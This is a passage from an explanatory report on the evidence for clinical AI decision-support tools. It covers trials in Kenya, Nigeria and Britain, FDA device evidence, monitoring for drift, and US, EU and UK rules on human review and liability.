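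Patients' own reports were inconclusive. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. Satisfaction may also be a poor guide to the quality of care, because patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely than others to seek care elsewhere.

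Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, and reviewers found none in which the advice had caused harm. In three, the tool had failed to suggest a safer course. Two patients died. One was a young adult with chest pain. The tool had produced several red alerts in the background, but the clinician did not have access to it. The other was an infant whose clinician had the tool but may never have seen its alerts. If reporting was complete, finding no harm in about 20,600 visits means the rate of harm was below 1 in 6,900, with 95% confidence. Voluntary reports are rarely complete, so the actual upper limit is higher.

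### Better notes without clearly better outcomes

A randomised trial then tested how almost the same tool affected patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. It had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0%).

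After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool as without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Before adjustment, failure was more common with the tool because the groups were unevenly spread. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the group without it. The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

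The trial was small for such a rare outcome. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.6% at the usual significance level and power would take about 17,000 patients in each group, before allowing for the design effect. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that detecting an effect on hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

The notes improved again. The odds that experts would consider the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool. A panel also examined the advice in 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of it safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their choice unjustified in 72%. This trial gave clinicians no incentive to respond, so much of the possible benefit may have been lost at that stage.

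Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, had health workers at two Nigerian clinics write care plans, then gave them a language model's feedback and the option to revise. The workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic doctors who read the notes preferred the revised plans. But doctors at the clinics, who examined and treated the same patients without knowing which plan was which, saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests showed no significant increase in the detection of the conditions tested.

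The Nigerian result is the best reason for caution about the large effects in the first Penda study. The three studies support the claim that this kind of adviser improves records and some recorded decisions, but not yet the claim that it makes patients healthier.

### Faster reports and unused stethoscopes

In two large British trials published in 2026, the benefit of the AI was lost at some step after the model produced its output. One of them, LungIMPACT, tested AI that moved suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the radiologist's queue. The trial covered 93,326 X-rays from 86,945 patients, according to UHB's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. Radiologists reported faster, but UCLH (2026), the hospital trust that led the trial, said patients did not get a cancer diagnosis significantly sooner. ReachMD's *AI Chest X-Ray Prioritization Did Not Shorten Lung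 Cancer Pathway* (2026) reported that the median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without prioritisation. Faster reporting makes little difference if the patient then waits weeks for the scan. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, advise against reordering the queue in this setting.

The second trial, TRICORDER, tested a stethoscope with three algorithms for detecting heart failure, irregular heart rhythms and valve disease. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 96 general practices with 701,933 registered patients to receive the stethoscope and 109 practices with 851,242 patients to go without it. Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that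 detection did not rise significantly in the practices with the stethoscope.

Many GPs did not use the device consistently, and Health Tech World's *AI stethoscope detects serious heart conditions faster in primary care, study finds* (2026) reported higher detection when they used it as intended. This comparison is weaker than the randomised one because GPs may have used the stethoscope more on patients they already suspected of having heart disease, who would have had more diagnoses anyway.

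### Counting the evidence for authorised devices

A 2026 review in *PLOS Digital Health* by Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, covered every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All authorised AI devices | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
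| Results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient-centred outcomes included survival, serious illness, quality of life and the ability to carry out daily activities. Most of the 34 trials measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar substitute for these outcomes, and 25 had no more than 500 participants. Radiology accounted for 1,059 devices but only three of the trials. The reviewers classed four of the 34 trials as retrospective in their own table, so their count of prospective trials is slightly too high.

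In other respects it is probably too low. The reviewers found trials by collecting ClinicalTrials.gov identifiers from the FDA's summaries of the devices. These summaries would usually omit a trial that started after authorisation or that the manufacturer didn't mention. The reviewers also did not search the ISRCTN registry, which lists LungIMPACT (*Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time*, 2023). MASAI is on ClinicalTrials.gov and tested Transpara, an FDA-cleared product, but the reviewers seem to have missed it, because they list no trial conducted in a single country outside the United States, as MASAI was. They also ran an automated search of published papers for device names and outcome terms, but did not search systematically for unregistered studies.

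Counts of clinically tested devices are higher when the definition of testing is looser. An earlier review described by MedTech Dive, which accepted any test in patient care or on newly collected data, counted 148 devices with prospective validation, 22 of them in randomised trials. Hayes's *Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (2025) reports that 505 of 903 devices had some clinical performance study when the FDA cleared them. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports a formal clinical trial for 8.6% of devices and no clinical testing for 22.8%.

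The figure of three therefore means that a hospital starting from the FDA's public record would find patient-outcome evidence for almost no product, not that only three devices have ever been tested on patient outcomes. Abulibdeh and colleagues didn't compare these devices with ones without AI, so such evidence may be just as rare for other equipment.

### Monitoring after release

A hospital that buys a product with little outcome evidence has to collect some of its own, starting with local validation. The hospital runs the model on its past patients, then on current ones without showing staff the alerts, and uses the results to set the alert threshold. This would have exposed the weakness of the original Epic sepsis model before any nurse saw an alert.

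A model can become less accurate during use because of drift. Its inputs may change, for example when a laboratory buys a new analyser, or the same inputs may come to mean something different, as when a new virus causes the same fever as a bacterial infection. Accuracy can fall while the computer appears to work normally, according to *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026). The paper reviewed 44 studies of monitoring and governance for machine-learning systems in many fields and found that few had tested their methods in realistic use.

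Changes in the inputs are quick to detect because every patient provides data, but a fall in accuracy takes longer to detect. Suppose an alert's sensitivity drops from 80% to 70% at a hospital with 20 sepsis cases a month. With the usual statistical settings, the hospital needs about 137 cases, or almost seven months of data, to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. During that time the alert misses about 14 patients it would previously have caught.

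A correct alert may also later count as false if a nurse's response to it keeps the patient from becoming seriously ill. Retraining the model on such records could make it less likely to flag similar patients.

Override logs record how clinicians respond to advice. Penda's rate of unresolved red alerts was an unusually useful measure because it could be compared with the rate in the silent version. But a clinician can also clear an alert by accepting wrong advice or rewording a note. Penda showed clinicians their rank on this measure, and about 4% of the red-alert advice in the later trial was unsafe or inappropriate. Pressure to clear every alert would raise *a*, the share of wrong advice that people accept, so hospitals should review samples of accepted advice as well as overrides.

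Adverse-event reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure. US manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause them. Hospitals have reporting duties too. But a report may not establish what the software displayed or how often people used it without trouble, as the TruDi reports showed.

When monitoring finds a problem, the developer may want to retrain the model. A significant change to an authorised device normally needs a new FDA review. In a predetermined change control plan, the developer describes the intended changes, the tests each must pass and the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without another submission. A plan for a sepsis alert might allow yearly retraining of the model, provided that sensitivity stays above 85% on patients whose data weren't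 used to develop it and false alerts don't increase.

Such a plan can control *e*, but a more accurate model can make a previously useful human check harmful. In a plan for decision support, the developer should therefore specify when it will repeat the reader study as well as the accuracy test.

In late 2025, the FDA was still seeking comments on how to monitor AI-enabled medical devices. The topics included performance measures, triggers for reassessment and the interaction between people and AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The agency said the request did not set new expectations.

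### What airlines record and hospitals don't

Airlines routinely download recordings from ordinary flights and use software to find events such as an unstable approach or a late response to a resolution advisory. This flight-data monitoring lets them look for problems without waiting for accidents or complaints. International rules require this monitoring for large airliners, although the US version is voluntary. A trusted intermediary, often from the pilots' union, can ask the crew what happened without giving their names to management.

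Analyzing flight recordings finds events that nobody reports. Before the loss of Air France 447, for example, crews had not reported 6 of the airline's 15 known cases of unreliable airspeed. The recordings also include uneventful flights, so analysts can calculate how often these events happen.

Recordings seldom show why a pilot did something, so confidential reports are also collected in aviation. NASA has run the US reporting system since 1976 and removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA, which enforces the rules, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within 10 days. This gives pilots a reason to report that they followed a wrong instruction.

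Medicine has some of these parts. England has a national service for recording patient safety events, and US law protects the confidentiality of reports that hospitals send to patient safety organisations. But hospitals generally lack a routine record that connects the patient's data, the software version, the advice on the screen, the clinician's response and the outcome. Without that record, an investigator who receives a report often can't reconstruct the event. The United States also has no medical counterpart to the NTSB to investigate such events.

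Keeping the missing record is technically feasible. Penda stored the inputs, outputs and final notes for more than 8,000 model calls a day, though it had follow-up answers from fewer than half of its patients. Aviation records also have gaps. For example, the recorder on Air France 447 had not stored the flight director's advice.

Sharing the records between hospitals would be harder because hospitals define sepsis differently and choose different alert thresholds, whereas altitude means the same thing at every airline. But if the same fault affected 50 hospitals with 20 sepsis cases a month each, their combined data would reach 137 cases in about four days, instead of the roughly seven months one hospital would need.

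## What medical law expects of the human reviewer

Developers must show a regulator that their software is safe only if it counts as a medical device. In the United States, software that advises clinicians can avoid that status, partly because the clinician can check the reasons for the advice. European Union law also relies on a human reviewer, but it treats review as a requirement for regulated products rather than as grounds for exemption.

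### The four exemption tests

Congress created the US exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on it, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the version reissued on 29 January. Software must pass all four tests to be exempt. The names in the first column are shorthand.

| Test | What the software must do | Example that fails |
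| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Avoid processing medical images, or signals and patterns from medical measurements | A program that finds irregular heartbeats in an ECG trace |
| Information | Display or analyse accepted medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines | A risk score that uses genetic variants of unproven relevance |
| Recommendation | Support a health professional's decision without dictating it | An insulin calculator for patients |
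| Review | Let the professional independently review the basis of the advice | An alarm for stroke or sepsis |

The data test depends on fine distinctions. A laboratory's blood glucose result is acceptable, but a continuous monitor's readings are not, because they count as a pattern. Routine vital signs from separate visits generally pass, while hourly pulse and oxygen readings fail. A program that drafts a summary from a radiologist's written findings can avoid regulation, but it becomes a regulated device if it also analyses the image.

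Whether a product passes the tests for exemption doesn't always reflect how dangerous a mistake would be. Warnings about drug interactions and allergies can be exempt, although a missing warning could kill a patient. Developers usually apply the tests to their own products, though they can ask the FDA for a decision.

### What the clinician must be able to review

To pass the review test, the developer must intend clinicians to rely on their own judgement and not primarily on the software's recommendation. The FDA recommends giving them four kinds of information:

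- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients
- what data it needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be
- how the developer built and tested it, in plain language, including the results
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data

Two examples in the guidance show how disclosure affects whether a program counts as a device. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and rank approved drugs for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program is not a device because it identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and identifies those that best match the patient. The depression program doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest matches, so it is a device. Nothing in the examples suggests that the cancer program gives better advice.

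A third program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and tells doctors the program's purpose and overall performance. The program still fails, because doctors can't tell which data it took from the patient's record, whether the developer tested it on independent cases, or which factors most influenced the recommendation.

The review test sets no minimum accuracy. The recommended disclosures also don't include who paid for the software, information doctors would have needed about Practice Fusion's opioid alert.

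### What changed in January 2026

The FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, interpreted the exemption more narrowly.

| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single recommendation | Regulated, so developers had to offer a list | Not enforced if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests |
| Risk scores | Failed the recommendation test | Several examples that the FDA will leave alone |
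| Time-critical use | Failed the recommendation test | Fails the review test |
| Description of the method | Detailed | A summary suited to the user, with the most relevant facts first |

The change on single recommendations is a policy of enforcement discretion, meaning the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules. The software still fails the recommendation test and is legally still a device. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that this lets the agency withdraw the policy later. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, adds that the FDA has not explained how to decide when only one option is appropriate.

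The policy makes sense for software that recommends an antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier prescriptions. If only one drug is suitable, showing two unsuitable ones as well doesn't help the doctor review the recommendation. But the policy now gives developers a reason to conclude that their software's first choice is the only appropriate one.

The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias to the review test. It defines the term to include commission and omission errors, and says the bias increases in urgent situations because the user can't properly consider other information. That is plausible, although the experiments described earlier hardly tested time pressure. The move changes little in practice because time-critical software was already regulated, though neither version defines "time-critical".

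Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, presented the revision as a way to promote AI innovation, but the text barely mentions AI, except as one of the methods a developer might describe. At a public briefing in March, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that software using a large language model may pass the review test if it sufficiently enables independent review, but he did not say what would be sufficient.

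### Two predictions of heart risk

The guidance illustrates the time limit with two examples. One program predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It produces a single score, so it fails the recommendation test. If it passes the other three tests and a single score is clinically appropriate, the FDA will not enforce its device requirements. A similar program that predicts an event in the next 24 hours also fails the review test and remains a regulated device.

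The FDA's reason is that the clinician doesn't have enough time to consider the basis of the 24-hour prediction. If nobody can check the advice in time, its safety depends on the software, so a regulator should examine the software. Aviation regulators apply similar reasoning to resolution advisories, although they also require pilots to obey them.

But the period a prediction covers is different from the time available to check it. A cardiologist who sees a 24-hour warning on a morning ward round may have half an hour to study the patient's record, while a GP who sees a ten-year risk score may have only part of a ten-minute appointment. The FDA partly accepts this, since the official at the briefing said that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours fails.

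This leaves developers without a clear boundary. The briefing slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), list a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant among those the FDA will not regulate. They list a program that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as a time-critical device, but don't give its prediction period. Gonzalez and Newberger could not tell what prediction period would qualify.

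A more serious problem is that a clinician with enough time may still be unable to find the error. QRISK2 was much like the FDA's first example, and GPs did not notice its coding error for years. The recommended disclosures could have helped. If the screen had listed the diagnoses behind each score, a GP who knew the patient might have seen that one was missing. But the GP would have had to compare the list with the record every time, and automatic filling was supposed to make that check unnecessary.

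A fault in long-term advice can also affect many people before anyone notices it, as happened with QRISK2. Each patient faced less immediate danger than someone with a missed heart attack, but the total harm could be large.

### Whether a plain-language basis makes review effective

Reviewing a recommendation is useful only if it makes the clinician more likely to reject wrong advice than correct advice. A general description of the software is the same for every patient. It can help a clinician spot a patient outside the group the developer tested it on, such as a child when the tests included only adults. For patients inside that group, knowing that the software is right 95% of the time doesn't help the clinician identify the 5% of cases in which it is wrong.

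Facts about the individual patient can be more useful. For example, a note that a blood result is missing can help a doctor choose which recommendations to check first, much as a good confidence score does. But the doctor gets no such warning when the software makes an error with complete data.

Giving reasons can also make wrong advice more convincing, as citing sources did in the dermatology experiment. A program could follow the FDA's recommendations on disclosure and still have this effect. The agency says that developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software passes the review test, but when the official was asked what evidence would be suitable, he or she said the FDA had no specific recommendations. The law therefore relies on the clinician as a safeguard without requiring evidence of what share of wrong advice clinicians accept.

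Many developers thought the 2022 guidance asked for too much. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise device companies, describe its disclosures as almost impossible to provide, especially for companies that wanted to protect trade secrets, and they welcome the shorter summaries. Other critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that the FDA was adding conditions that Congress never wrote. Shorter summaries may also be safer, because a busy doctor is more likely to read one page than forty.

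Gonzalez and Newberger nevertheless worry that the FDA may have put innovation somewhat ahead of patient safety, because risk scores and likely diagnoses can harm patients if nobody has properly validated them. The agency made these changes without asking for public comment. In its *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026), the Minnesota Medical Association objects that no national policy governs clinical AI that falls outside device regulation.

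The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, wants better explanations and outside checks on them. According to AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, the information doctors need may include a grading of the medical evidence. Hearing Review's *AMA adopts new policy for transparency in AI tools for medical care* reports that the association wants third parties, not developers, to judge whether a tool is explainable. An independent judge could catch a vague or incomplete explanation, but only a test with clinicians could show whether an explanation helps them reject wrong advice.

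Another US rule requires disclosure whether or not the software is a medical device. Since January 2025, companies that sell federally certified health-record systems have had to show users 31 items about each predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's purpose, its training data, how the developer tested it and how often it is updated. A hospital can use them to compare products or plan local validation, but a nurse facing an alert is unlikely to read all 31. In December 2025, the federal health IT office that wrote the rule proposed removing these requirements. If they are removed, hospitals would have to negotiate for this information when they buy a system.

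### The FDA's questions about generative AI

In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. On 18 August, the FDA had published a discussion paper on such devices, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance, even in draft, and the agency says it neither proposes policy nor sets out what evidence developers will need.

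*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) suggests judging risk by what the software does and by what could happen if someone relied on a wrong output. It lists four levels of activity. The examples here are invented.

| Activity | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Non-directive | Summarises the history of a patient on blood thinners |
| Directs action | Recommends a new dose |
| Takes action under a professional's supervision | Changes the dose while a doctor watches |
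| Fully autonomous | Changes the dose with no clinician involved |

The same activity is riskier with a blood thinner than with a skin cream, because a wrong dose of a blood thinner can cause fatal bleeding. EASA's proposals for aircraft also combine the software's authority with the severity of a failure.

Lenz explains the order of the four levels by saying that human oversight decreases towards full autonomy, so a wrong output becomes more likely to cause harm. How much more likely depends on how often the human reviewer catches errors. Suppose the software recommends the wrong dose for 2% of patients and doctors accept 90% of those recommendations. Wrong doses then reach 1.8% of patients with the doctor's review and 2% without it. Moving from advice to full autonomy would add little risk of this kind, even though it would look like a large step on the FDA's scale. Advice of this kind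 therefore needs almost as much evidence as an autonomous system, unless the developer can show that doctors catch its errors.

The FDA is considering competency tests for generative AI devices before they are sold. The agency says it drew on how human clinicians are assessed and credentialed, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The evaluation would begin with benchmarking, which would use standard sets of questions and data to test the device's clinical knowledge, analysis and safety. Clinical confirmation would follow, and could use past patients' data, a silent trial, actors playing patients, expert review of the outputs, or a prospective study.

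Some of these methods leave out the clinician's response. If the FDA accepted a silent trial or a review of stored cases as sufficient evidence for decision support, a developer could pass without testing the human reviewer. The comparison with medical training has a similar weakness, because a licensing exam tests the person who will make the decisions, while an exam for advice software tests only the software and not the clinician using it.

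The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. This would suit products that change often, but patients would bear the risk until monitoring revealed a fault, which could take months at a single hospital. Lenz doubts that the FDA would accept more uncertainty, because it has been reluctant to do so for other devices despite guidance that allows it.

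Many developers build on another company's general-purpose model, called a foundation model. One idea in the paper is to let that company voluntarily file information about its model with the FDA, so that device makers could refer to the file with permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing would not authorise the model for any medical use and that device makers would still have to prove their own products safe. The file could go out of date if the company changed the model, so the FDA asks what contracts and technical controls could help device makers detect updates.

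The paper also covers agents, which can plan and carry out several steps or use other software. An agent might read a patient's record, order a blood test and draft a prescription, so a doctor who sees only the prescription could miss an error in an earlier step. The FDA says that some agents may not be devices and asks whether any that are devices need additional safeguards. It has not proposed separate rules for agents.

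Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't explain which generative products count as devices, how much evidence each level of risk requires, or how the levels relate to the three existing classes of medical device. Formal rules for generative AI could take years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. Lenz's main criticism is that the FDA's paper doesn't discuss how developers should specify what a product with varying outputs has to do. Without a specification, it is hard to decide what counts as passing a test.

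The FDA received hundreds of comments by the October deadline (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The AMA called for oversight in proportion to risk (AMA, October 2026). Groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because they believe the companies are best placed to evaluate their own products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current methods and opposes extra monitoring that ignores a product's risk.

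Both groups are partly right. Developers are best able to test the model, but they can't see how a particular hospital's staff respond to it unless the hospital shares its records.

### Human oversight in Europe and Britain

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

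Awareness alone is a weak protection, as the mixed results of training showed. The requirement for authority is more practical, because a junior doctor who isn't allowed to overrule the software can't act as a safeguard. But Article 14 does not limit how much wrong advice the overseer may accept, so a manufacturer could provide every required control without showing that people use them well.

EU device rules put most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The Act classes an AI device that needs this assessment as high-risk. A learned version of the FDA's long-term heart-risk score would therefore probably face both sets of rules in Europe, while the FDA would leave it alone in the United States.

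The 2024 text of the Act applies these duties to AI medical devices from 2 August 2027. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 delay this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Either way, as of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind makers of most AI medical devices. Emergency triage systems are listed separately. Their original date was 2 August 2026, which the amendments delay to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Another Commission proposal, from December 2025, would exempt medical devices from the Act's direct high-risk requirements but allow similar ones to be added through device law.

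Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act and regulates medical AI mainly through its general rules for medical devices. The MHRA usually treats decision support as a device if it applies automated reasoning, even a simple calculation. Software that only provides reference information may fall outside the rules, because the clinician then relies on their own knowledge. This exemption is narrower than the American one, since software does not qualify by showing the basis of its calculations.

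Software that counts as a medical device doesn't always get much outside scrutiny in Britain, though. Rules from 2002 put much medical software in the lowest risk class, where the manufacturer can declare compliance without an independent assessment. The MHRA has long planned to move riskier software into higher classes, and in 2025 the government set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. In England, the clinical safety standards for developers and hospitals also apply.

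### Who is liable for wrong advice

If a patient is harmed, a lawyer could sue the clinician for careless treatment, the hospital for choosing or running the software badly, or the developer for a defective product. In October 2026, the AMA published a brief (AMA) that gave separate responsibilities to each of the three. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the association's argument that doctors shouldn't be expected to prevent AI from harming patients when so much of its development and use is outside their control.

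The following month, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. In one of its examples, software recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may have no way to verify the inputs (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). The AMA also wants developers to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations. If a hospital, insurer or technology vendor requires doctors to use a product, the AMA wants that organisation to be held responsible for harmful errors.

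Hospitals agree that developers should be responsible for monitoring their products, and say that opaque models make faults hard to find. But under the AMA's policy, a hospital that made an alert compulsory could be liable for it too. That seems fair for faults the hospital controls, such as a badly chosen threshold or an untested connection to the laboratory, but less so for a flaw in the training data that the developer never disclosed.

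An indemnification clause in a vendor's contract can make a hospital pay the developer's legal losses, even if only the developer could have prevented the error. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's brief targets these clauses.

In Alabama, a patient's family brought a wrongful-death claim involving software that screened for heart abnormalities. Bettelheim reports that the developer was not held liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts reason the same way, a contract clause could protect a developer without any evidence that doctors were able to catch the software's errors. But this is one state's ruling, and Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis told Bettelheim that courts around the country are increasingly holding companies responsible for what their AI systems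 do.

Patients may struggle to win against any of the three. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief, says patients could find it hard to get information about how a product works, propose a reasonable alternative design, or prove that the AI caused the injury. The defendants may also blame one another. A routine record of the AI's advice and clinicians' responses would help settle such disputes, but most hospitals lack one.

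Liability also affects how doctors respond to AI advice. Courts judge doctors by the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful colleague would have done. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that this standard may come to include using AI. Overruling the software would then be harder to defend, so a doctor worried about lawsuits might follow it even when it was wrong.

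The AMA's proposed protection could have the same effect. If doctors were safe from lawsuits when they followed a product's advice but not when they rejected it, following it would be the safer choice for them. A law could avoid this by protecting doctors who record a reasonable check, whichever way they decide. But there is little evidence that making doctors liable for every error would improve their checking. Imposed accountability did not clearly help the pilots in the earlier experiment, and legal pressure would not have helped a GP see the missing codes behind a QRISK2 score.
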